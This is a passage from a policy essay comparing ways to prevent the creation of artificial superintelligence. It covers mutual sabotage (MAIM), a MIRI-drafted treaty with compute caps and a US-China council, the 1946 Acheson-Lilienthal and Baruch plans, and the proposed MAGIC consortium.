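Governments must also take the danger seriously before they will act on it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments will see the stakes in time, and Abecassis shares this doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers prepare against rivals' technology even when little is at stake. But preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which makes a preventive war less likely but also weakens the threat behind MAIM.

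### Setting the project back

The RAND critics also doubted that an attack would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attackers could concentrate on weak points, such as the chip supply chain, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. Blocking the supply of chips would hurt a project that was still expanding more than one that already had the chips it needed.

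Even a threat that would succeed may fail to deter. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a government which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, so it may as well try. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *V* be the value a government places on reaching ASI first, *p* the chance that rivals stop it, and *C* any further harm it suffers if they do, beyond losing the project. Compared with giving up, going ahead is worthwhile whenever

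(1 − *p*)*V* > *pC*.

If the government loses nothing when its project is stopped (*C* = 0), it should go ahead even if rivals stop nine projects out of ten. At those odds, it will hold back only if *C* is more than a ninth of *V*, the value of success. When success would bring lasting military supremacy, a ninth of its value is a great deal, and the loss of computers alone may not be that large.

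Hendrycks and Khoja have two replies. First, they argue that MAIM can help without stopping a determined state, because the state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might avoid recursion in favour of less provocative methods. Second, they argue that a state that ignored warnings and fortified its project would confirm its hostile intentions, and its rivals could then justifiably go further. Hendrycks and Khoja think few governments would persist at that point. In the formula, the fear of wider conflict raises *C*. But this means that MAIM deters best when it carries a real risk of war, which is what its critics most dislike.

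### Keeping the peace

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia and may mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the balance could get worse with time. If developers learned to resist hackers and other saboteurs, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack. The MAIM proposal calls for states to avoid fortifying projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Yet good security also keeps out criminals and terrorists, and the EU's AI Act already requires companies to protect their most powerful models against theft.

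It is unclear whether one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres. Rendall and colleagues discuss preventive attacks in general and do not assess MAIM by name. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Taiwan adds to the danger because China and the United States could already fight over the island, and its chip factories raise the stakes.

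They also describe how a race could cause a war that neither side intended. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think and tempt them to hand decisions to machines, perhaps even those about nuclear launches. Because AI power is hard to measure, both sides may expect to win. A country may also enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided because it does not know that hackers have compromised its forces. This last danger is especially relevant to MAIM, which depends on states secretly breaking into each other's systems.

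In defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja say that rational states will threaten a rival's ASI project whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. They argue that agreed steps and regular talks would at least make the threats more predictable. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost all hope of sabotaging or stealing from the leaders. These claims hold if governments believe that one project could soon dominate the world. Mazarr reports that so far neither American officials nor Chinese experts seem to expect such a sudden, decisive defeat. If he is right, states that openly prepare to sabotage one another could create the hostility that MAIM is supposed to manage.

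Mazarr would have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI development, while keeping up in AI and protecting their societies against its misuse. They would also harden, hide and disperse their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. These measures might well make war less likely, but they could not enforce an AI restriction. Each state would give up the means of stopping its rival's project, and hidden, dispersed data centres would be harder to inspect if the two later agreed on a ban.

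### What the threat leaves alone

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) restrains a state's bid for dominance through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes it, aims to make AI progress more stable rather than halt it, and calls on states to remain competitive in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect mutual deterrence to slow both sides down, but slower progress can still lead to superintelligence.

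Suppose American and Chinese developers stay three months apart for eight years, and each new model is only slightly better than the last. Both countries would end up with ASI without either ever having a monopoly, so neither government would see a reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when their capabilities were probably only months apart, and Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps. If they are right, a red line meant to prevent a monopoly might never be crossed.

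The risk of losing control of an AI could still give states a reason to act, and Hendrycks and Khoja say it would make a recursion alarming even to a state's allies. But a government running a similar project has less reason to sabotage a dangerous one abroad, since its rival could sabotage that project in return. Rendall and colleagues warn that competition rewards developers who skip safety work, and that when many groups judge the risk separately, the least cautious one determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on human-level AI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. MAIM might deter the most ambitious of these projects without making the others more careful.

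Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the standoff will end with several states jointly supervising a slower recursion, accepting little risk and sharing the benefits. That would be a success for someone who mainly fears Chinese or American domination, but anyone who wants a ban on ASI would see it as a delayed failure.

### Performance on the three tests

Unlike hegemonic enforcement, mutual sabotage can threaten the strongest state's own ASI project. It would also work fairly well against a small country, which could not retaliate much against a superpower. It is weakest when the great powers advance together. It may also work only temporarily, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make ASI possible on widely available hardware, leaving no giant data centre to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move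 to something easier to verify.

The normative legitimacy of threatening sabotage rests on self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, which they think states could regard as an act of war. That is a serious argument when the target really is pursuing dominance, but the owner of a weather centre wrecked by mistake would have nowhere to appeal. Most countries would have no say, although a war between the great powers could ruin them too. As for sociological legitimacy, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building ASI as a grave provocation, though they expect this to change as governments grasp the danger. Until it does, much of the world would probably blame the state that carried out the sabotage.

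Mutual sabotage does best at preventing abuse of power. There is no central enforcer for a faction to capture, and a regime that tried to use ASI to make itself permanent would face rivals determined to stop it. But smaller abuses would be hard to prevent. A government could cripple a foreign competitor and claim it was acting for safety. Spies who broke into a laboratory to check for a forbidden model could also copy it, spreading the technology they were supposed to contain.

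Governments could use the same threat to enforce a shared rule. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The strikes would do the same damage as under MAIM, but the attacking states would be enforcing a limit they had also accepted.

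## A treaty enforced by its member states

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each government decides for itself what would justify an attack. States that sign a treaty agree on this beforehand, accept the same limits themselves, and use their own agencies and armed forces against violators. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted such a treaty, with fifteen articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. David Abecassis also wrote *Refining MAIM*.

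### The case for a treaty

A treaty can limit American and Chinese developers alike, which avoids the main objection to enforcement by a dominant state. Governments that helped write a rule know what it forbids and can defend it at home as their own choice. They have less reason to evade it than a rule imposed by a foreign government.

A treaty also leaves power divided among its members. If a faction took control of the treaty's inspectors, the members would still have their own spies, courts and armies, and could ignore the inspectors' orders. A member that thinks the others are abusing the treaty can leave, which gives the others a reason not to abuse it.

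Aschenbrenner objected that each party would expect the other to break out. How much that fear weakens a treaty depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Suppose a government assigns 10 points to both sides complying, 6 to racing alone, 2 to both sides racing, and 0 to complying while its rival races. Racing alone scores below mutual compliance because the government's system might escape control. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The government should comply whenever *p* exceeds one third, and good inspections can raise *p* well above that.

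A government that is sure it can control superintelligence might assign 12 points to racing alone. Racing is then worth 10*p* + 2, which is always more than complying. Inspections cannot persuade that government to comply, so it will do so only if it expects others to stop or punish it.

Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the danger would want to comply. Their treaty includes inspections to reassure those leaders and force to deal with the rest. They also want it to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country's developers would probably catch up in a couple of years.

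### What the agreement would forbid

Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. That limit is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Several developers had exceeded the limit by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, let officials examine its data under supervision, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

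People could keep using existing models. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The agreement would therefore limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, to prevent large improvements.

Governments have previously agreed to limits that required them to give up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. As Scher and colleagues point out, such precedents are evidence that states will sign a treaty of this kind, but not that it will work.

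The agreement would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a site open to inspectors. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Private owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

A limit of 16 H100s is far below the threshold in the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which starts at about 750. The limit is so low because even a small cluster can do a lot of computation if nobody interrupts it. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and would reach 10²² operations in about a week. A cheat using them would need two years to reach 10²⁴, or five years at a more realistic 40 percent of top speed.

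But training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer operations every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by two thirds annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the same sixteen chips could train it in a week without anyone's permission.

The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues concede that this is normally a bad idea, but they argue that the cap on training would otherwise stop working within a few years. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. Each member would have an agency to explain the limits to researchers and penalise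 those who broke them, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other member countries.

### A council of two

The agreement would create a Coalition Technical Body to keep the register of chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body. The two countries would also set and fund the agreement's budget, and they would appoint the technical body's Director-General and could dismiss them.

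The Director-General could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the computation that training needs, and the Director-General halves the cap. If China objects, the old cap returns a month later. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a defence against pressure to loosen the limits, but it also makes them hard to tighten.

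Other members would have much less influence, because they would consent to the treaty when they joined but have no vote on later amendments. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore these, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as Washington and Beijing agreed on them. For example, Brazil could join when the cap was 10²⁴ operations and see it lowered to 10²³ a year later.

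Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic. They argue that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a council of two can respond faster than a large one. They leave room for more members and expect other powerful countries to bargain for seats.

### A small country outside the agreement

To see how enforcement would work, suppose a small, rich country never signed and has smuggled in 3,000 chips as fast as H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten days. An American intelligence agency notices the electricity they use and tells the technical body. (The agreement encourages members to watch outsiders but does not oblige them to.)

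The Council could ask the small country for information or propose a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspicious site. A member would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours, but the small country is not a member, so it refuses. The dispute procedure is also for members only, so nobody has to put the accusation to the country formally or wait for its answer.

Members would then put pressure on the country. They could restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If that failed, or if there was no time for it, they could take what the agreement calls "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These must be necessary and proportionate, and nobody may use them as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its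 targets and what would make it stop, though it can wait until it is safe to do so.

Any member could take these actions alone, because the Council reviews them only afterwards. The agreement also assumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Our small country may only want a chatbot that speaks its language well. If it trained one with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, half of what DeepSeek-R1 took, members could treat this as an attempt to build superintelligence. The agreement would give the country no hearing at which to deny it.

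All this would probably work against a weak country. The country would also be somewhat safer than under mutual sabotage, because it could find out exactly what was forbidden, and an attack would have to end once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had stopped. Other members would have promised not to retaliate against a justified attack, which would make a wider war less likely.

If the attack turned out to be unjustified, the Council could reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions against it. But either step would require consensus, so if the attacker were the United States, it could block its own punishment.

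### An accused council member

Now suppose the United States is the suspect. An engineer defects to China with evidence that 20,000 unregistered chips are running under a military base in Nevada. China sends a complaint to Washington, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. In those five days, the chips, running at 40 percent of top speed, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the limit. The same rules would apply if the two countries swapped roles.

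The United States replies that the computers simulate nuclear explosions. China requests a challenge inspection, which requires consensus on the Council, where the United States has one of the two seats. The articles on the Council, inspections, disputes and protective actions do not require an accused member to abstain. The United States votes no, which blocks the inspection. Even if it had voted yes, it could have rejected individual inspectors, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the team.

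The Council also needs consensus to find that the United States broke the agreement, make it give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions, so the United States can block any of these steps.

If China had credible evidence, it could still act alone by imposing sanctions, hacking the data centre or bombing it. The United States has promised not to treat a justified protective action as aggression, but a government that has just blocked an inspection is unlikely to accept that an attack on its own base was justified. China could also veto any finding against itself. Every joint step between a complaint and an attack has failed, and the two countries return to sabotaging each other.

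The two governments would at least know more about each other. Most large clusters would be at registered sites, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments. The engineer would have been promised asylum. Washington's refusal of an inspection would also strengthen China's suspicion. So the agreement would help great powers detect each other's violations much more than it would help them judge or stop those violations.

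Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's rule on blocking inspections is almost the reverse of theirs. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. A council of two could not apply this rule fairly without a third party. If both members abstained, nobody would be left to decide, and if only the accused abstained, the accuser would decide alone.

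Leaving would also be difficult, at least for a weak member. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, though the United States could keep its chips unless another state was willing to fight over them. Other states could still take protective actions against a state after it left. A small country would therefore regain very little of the freedom it had given up.

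Scher and colleagues have good reason to make withdrawal hard, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but did not include it in the draft. The right to leave is supposed to protect members from abuse, but the more a country's departure would endanger everyone else, the more a treaty has to restrict that right.

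### Who else could decide

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same circle, includes the missing third parties. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same caps on training and the same 16-chip limit but would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats without vetoes, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other ten.

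A majority of this council could order a challenge inspection. If all members were present, eight votes could send inspectors to Nevada even if the United States and six other members objected. The agency would not share details of declared training runs unless it found a violation, whereas the technical body in the other draft would give them to the United States and China.

This council would be a fairer judge, but its fairness makes it harder to persuade governments to sign the treaty. A government that expected to veto inspections under the other draft might refuse to sign this one. The agency would also still need somebody to act on its decisions, since a vote of 14 to 1 would not by itself get inspectors into an American military base.

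In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty that would ban training above an agreed amount of computation. Its members would also commit to avoiding an AI arms race, protecting whistleblowers and preparing for emergencies. They would negotiate separately over an agency to enforce the cap. This might make it easier to agree on a ban quickly, but governments would have to settle enforcement, the hardest question, after they had agreed to the ban.

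Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would rely on the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. A developer could exceed a computation threshold if it accepted strict oversight. The institutes would form an international network to oversee audits of the developer's models, security and management, and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable.

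This treaty would require less of a government that doubts the danger, because large training runs could continue until the auditors found a problem, but the auditors would have to find it in time. Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits based on what a model can do, but settled for a cap on computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An institute might also hesitate to halt its own country's leading company, especially if the government funding the institute were proud of that company.

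The proposal with the most political support is much less demanding. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he had launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The first 22 leaders to sign it represented 20 countries and the European Union, and included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa.

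They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call does not propose a ban or a slowdown.

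Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, also favours a body like the IAEA within the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News' *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, relaying an interview with Politico. Støre suggested that the G7 and G20 groups of large economies could take up the issue.

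Even if the new body became as strong as the IAEA, it could not compel a great power. The IAEA's board can find that a country has broken its commitments and report it to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response there. None of the five was among the first signatories of the call.

An inspectorate could still be useful before there was anything to ban. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so the treaty's negotiators could assign inspections to an agency that already had staff and experience. At the Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei also proposed starting small. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop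 biological weapons, along with verification systems. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported in November on the UN secretary-general's more urgent timetable.

### Two great powers and everyone else

In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compare two ways for states to control a dangerous technology together. Under non-proliferation, the states that have the technology agree on how to use it and keep it from spreading. Under mutual restraint, states limit their own development or use of it and verify each other's compliance. Mutual restraint requires credible assurance that other states are not secretly developing or deploying what they gave up, which may be technically difficult with AI. Non-proliferation requires less proof from the leading states,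 but they must be willing and able to stop everyone else from acquiring the technology.

Non-proliferation alone would not prevent superintelligence, because the leading countries could still build it. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would therefore also restrain themselves and inspect each other. Together they would stop the technology from spreading to countries outside the agreement.

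The paper acknowledges that this arrangement depends heavily on power. It expects most countries to follow the two leaders, some because they come to fear superintelligence too and others for security or access to AI infrastructure. Sanctions could persuade the reluctant, and the coalition would suppress dangerous projects in countries that still refused. It could also deny those countries chips, using the same supply chain that lets Washington regulate foreign data centres today.

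A government that signs because it would otherwise lose its computers has consented, but not very freely. Governments that refuse to sign would be under hegemonic enforcement. But unlike the alliance Aschenbrenner wants, the dominant alliance here would include both main rivals and cap their training runs along with everyone else's. Neither rival could easily exempt itself without the other noticing.

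Rivalry between the United States and China might also give smaller countries some protection. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that competition for markets could limit collusion between the two and give countries like India some leverage. But it also warns that their talks about strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. The proposed agreement would give them the legal power to do so, and the other members could not outvote them.

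Taiwan would be in an especially awkward position, because the agreement could not work without its chip factories but China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would have to open its most valuable factories to a technical body whose decisions China could veto.

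Neither great power is close to signing such an agreement. In 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no political will for it and suggested reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and make yearly confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal adds that they would notify each other before major training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting binding limits. The AI incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles one part of this plan, but they have announced no exchange of information about training runs.

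Smaller countries could use the time to bargain. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed the September call. A country whose help the coalition needed could ask for a seat on the Executive Council in return. A third member might have judged the Nevada case more fairly than the United States or China. But as long as the Council acts by consensus, that member could not overrule the accused, and it would have its own veto.

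## A single authority above states

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States could keep inspectors out of a base in Nevada by voting no. A world authority could send them in anyway, decide whether the chips there broke the cap, and order the operators to switch them off. It would have the same powers in China.

Proposals for a body above states would give it one of three levels of power. At the weakest level, a global monopoly would do the dangerous AI work itself, everyone else would give up such work, and the monopoly's member states would stop anyone who continued. A single-field authority could compel any state to obey it on AI, and a world government could do so on any matter.

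The best argument for a single authority above states is that a ban on ASI must bind the states most able to break it. Enforcement by a dominant state exempts that state, mutual sabotage may let two rivals advance side by side, and the great powers in a treaty can block rulings against themselves. An authority in which no state had a veto would close these gaps. A government could also give up its own project more easily if its rival lost the right to one at the same time. A small country accused of cheating would have its case heard by a judge before any military action was taken against it.

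The United States once proposed something like this for nuclear weapons, when no other country had any.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency, chaired the group, and its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a way to make inspections work, but they concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban would fail if it relied on inspectors alone.

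The main difficulty for inspectors was that a plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so they would have to work out what its owner intended. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and pry into industrial secrets, and each obstruction could become a diplomatic quarrel. Few talented people would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

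Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that produced bomb material, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Nations could still operate research reactors and, later, power stations under licence.

If only the authority could mine uranium, violations would be much easier to recognise, because anyone else who mined it would be breaking the law, whatever their motive. The same rule would be harder to apply to AI chips, because banks, hospitals and weather services also use large computers, whereas uranium had few non-nuclear uses in 1946.

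Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", instead of giving the authority an army to guard its plants. If the Soviet Union seized four plants on its territory, for example, the United States could seize four on American territory, and neither country would have a head start in the new arms race.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The country would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) acknowledges that this would probably end the American monopoly sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might cut a year from the five a capable country would need to build a bomb.

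Part of the plan relied on the consultants' mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible. But the consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they made the authority responsible for redrawing it. An AI authority would need to do this often, because developers quickly learn to train the same model with fewer operations.

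### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but gave private industry a larger role and put far more weight on punishment. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists the offences that would bring penalties, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and interfering with its work.

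Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto such a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in this one field because he feared there would be no time for argument. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. An AI authority could have far less time, because whoever seized one of its data centres holding a finished model might be able to run the model the same day.

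Delegates privately called the clause on the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Some Americans thought it was unnecessary. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war. If they were unwilling to fight, winning a vote would not help them. Baruch's authority could have owned plants and inspected mines, but it would have had no forces to punish a great power, so in practice its members would have had to do that.

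The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each country would punish offenders on its own territory, and the veto would stay. In July, Gromyko said the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

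Another delegate, Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands, answered that states had broken earlier bans on weapons. His example, reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, was the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria. Thirty countries had signed it, but all the major states went on researching both. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram to Washington (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). He said it obscured the real issue, which was inspection.

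Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy those bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. On 31 December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history.

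### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed to any plan. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this account, since they show Stalin and Molotov, his foreign minister, following the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement.

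However, the American terms would have been hard for any Soviet leader to accept. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Many American officials also expected their atomic monopoly to last for years, so they saw little need to compromise.

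ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. The Soviets had a more specific worry. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, warned that any international authority would be "in reality, probably… American", and with ten votes against two he had reason to think so. Removing the veto looks fair to a government that expects to be in the majority. China and the United States might each ask how often they would win a vote in an AI authority.

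Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. The cause that matters most for AI is the conflict between openness and safety, which had little to do with Stalin's character. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet targets for its bombers.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the United States and the Soviet Union would have found it easier to strike a bargain in 1946 if they had been equally strong. The gap between the United States and China in AI is smaller. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But a bargain over AI would be harder in other ways, because AI is already worth a great deal to private companies, it is harder for outsiders to monitor than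 nuclear technology, and no disaster has shown the public its dangers as Hiroshima showed those of nuclear weapons.

The countries eventually settled for the IAEA, which has much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, June 2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly, for AI as well. That is a reasonable reading of the nuclear record, but partial enforcement left the great powers free to build tens of thousands of warheads, and an equivalent outcome for ASI would mean the ban had failed.

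### One global project for AI

The modern proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed MAGIC in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would work in a highly secure building cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap that Scher and colleagues later chose.

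MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023, redesign them until its researchers could prove them safe, and only then build slightly more capable ones. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait. It could do so because it would have no lawful competitor. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, so countries with no AI industry would have a reason to join.

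The members would still enforce the restrictions. They would make cloud companies block large training runs, and they would verify each other's compliance, keep a directory of chips and deny chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also wanted MAGIC itself to prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally, which would bring it closer to an authority over a single field.

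Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home and later turning those bans into a treaty, but they do not discuss whether governments could be persuaded. They concede that one institution would probably make slower progress on safety than many. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to secure.

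Secrecy may be a bigger problem than they allow. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce the explosive material, whereas someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

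It is also unclear whether MAGIC would enforce a ban on ASI or merely decide who gets to build it. Suppose its careful researchers have a 2 percent chance each year of losing control of what they make. That is far lower than the 33 percent a year from twenty such projects, but at that rate MAGIC's total risk over twenty years would also be 33 percent. Its supporters can answer that safety research would lower the yearly risk. Someone who believes nobody can control ASI would want an authority that inspects other people's data centres and builds nothing itself.

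That authority would lack inspectors who do research, which Barnard and colleagues considered essential because inspectors who don't may not recognise a new method of cheating. It could perhaps study existing models and ways to detect forbidden training without training stronger models itself.

More recently, researchers have looked for terms on which a leading country might accept a joint project. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, pointed to Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, so the United States began with a majority and later accepted a smaller share. This suggests that a leading country will share control if it doesn't have to give up much at the start. The Soviet Union, however, did not join, and in 1971 it founded a rival organisation,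 Intersputnik. That did no great harm in satellite communications, but a rival AGI project would defeat the purpose of a joint one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

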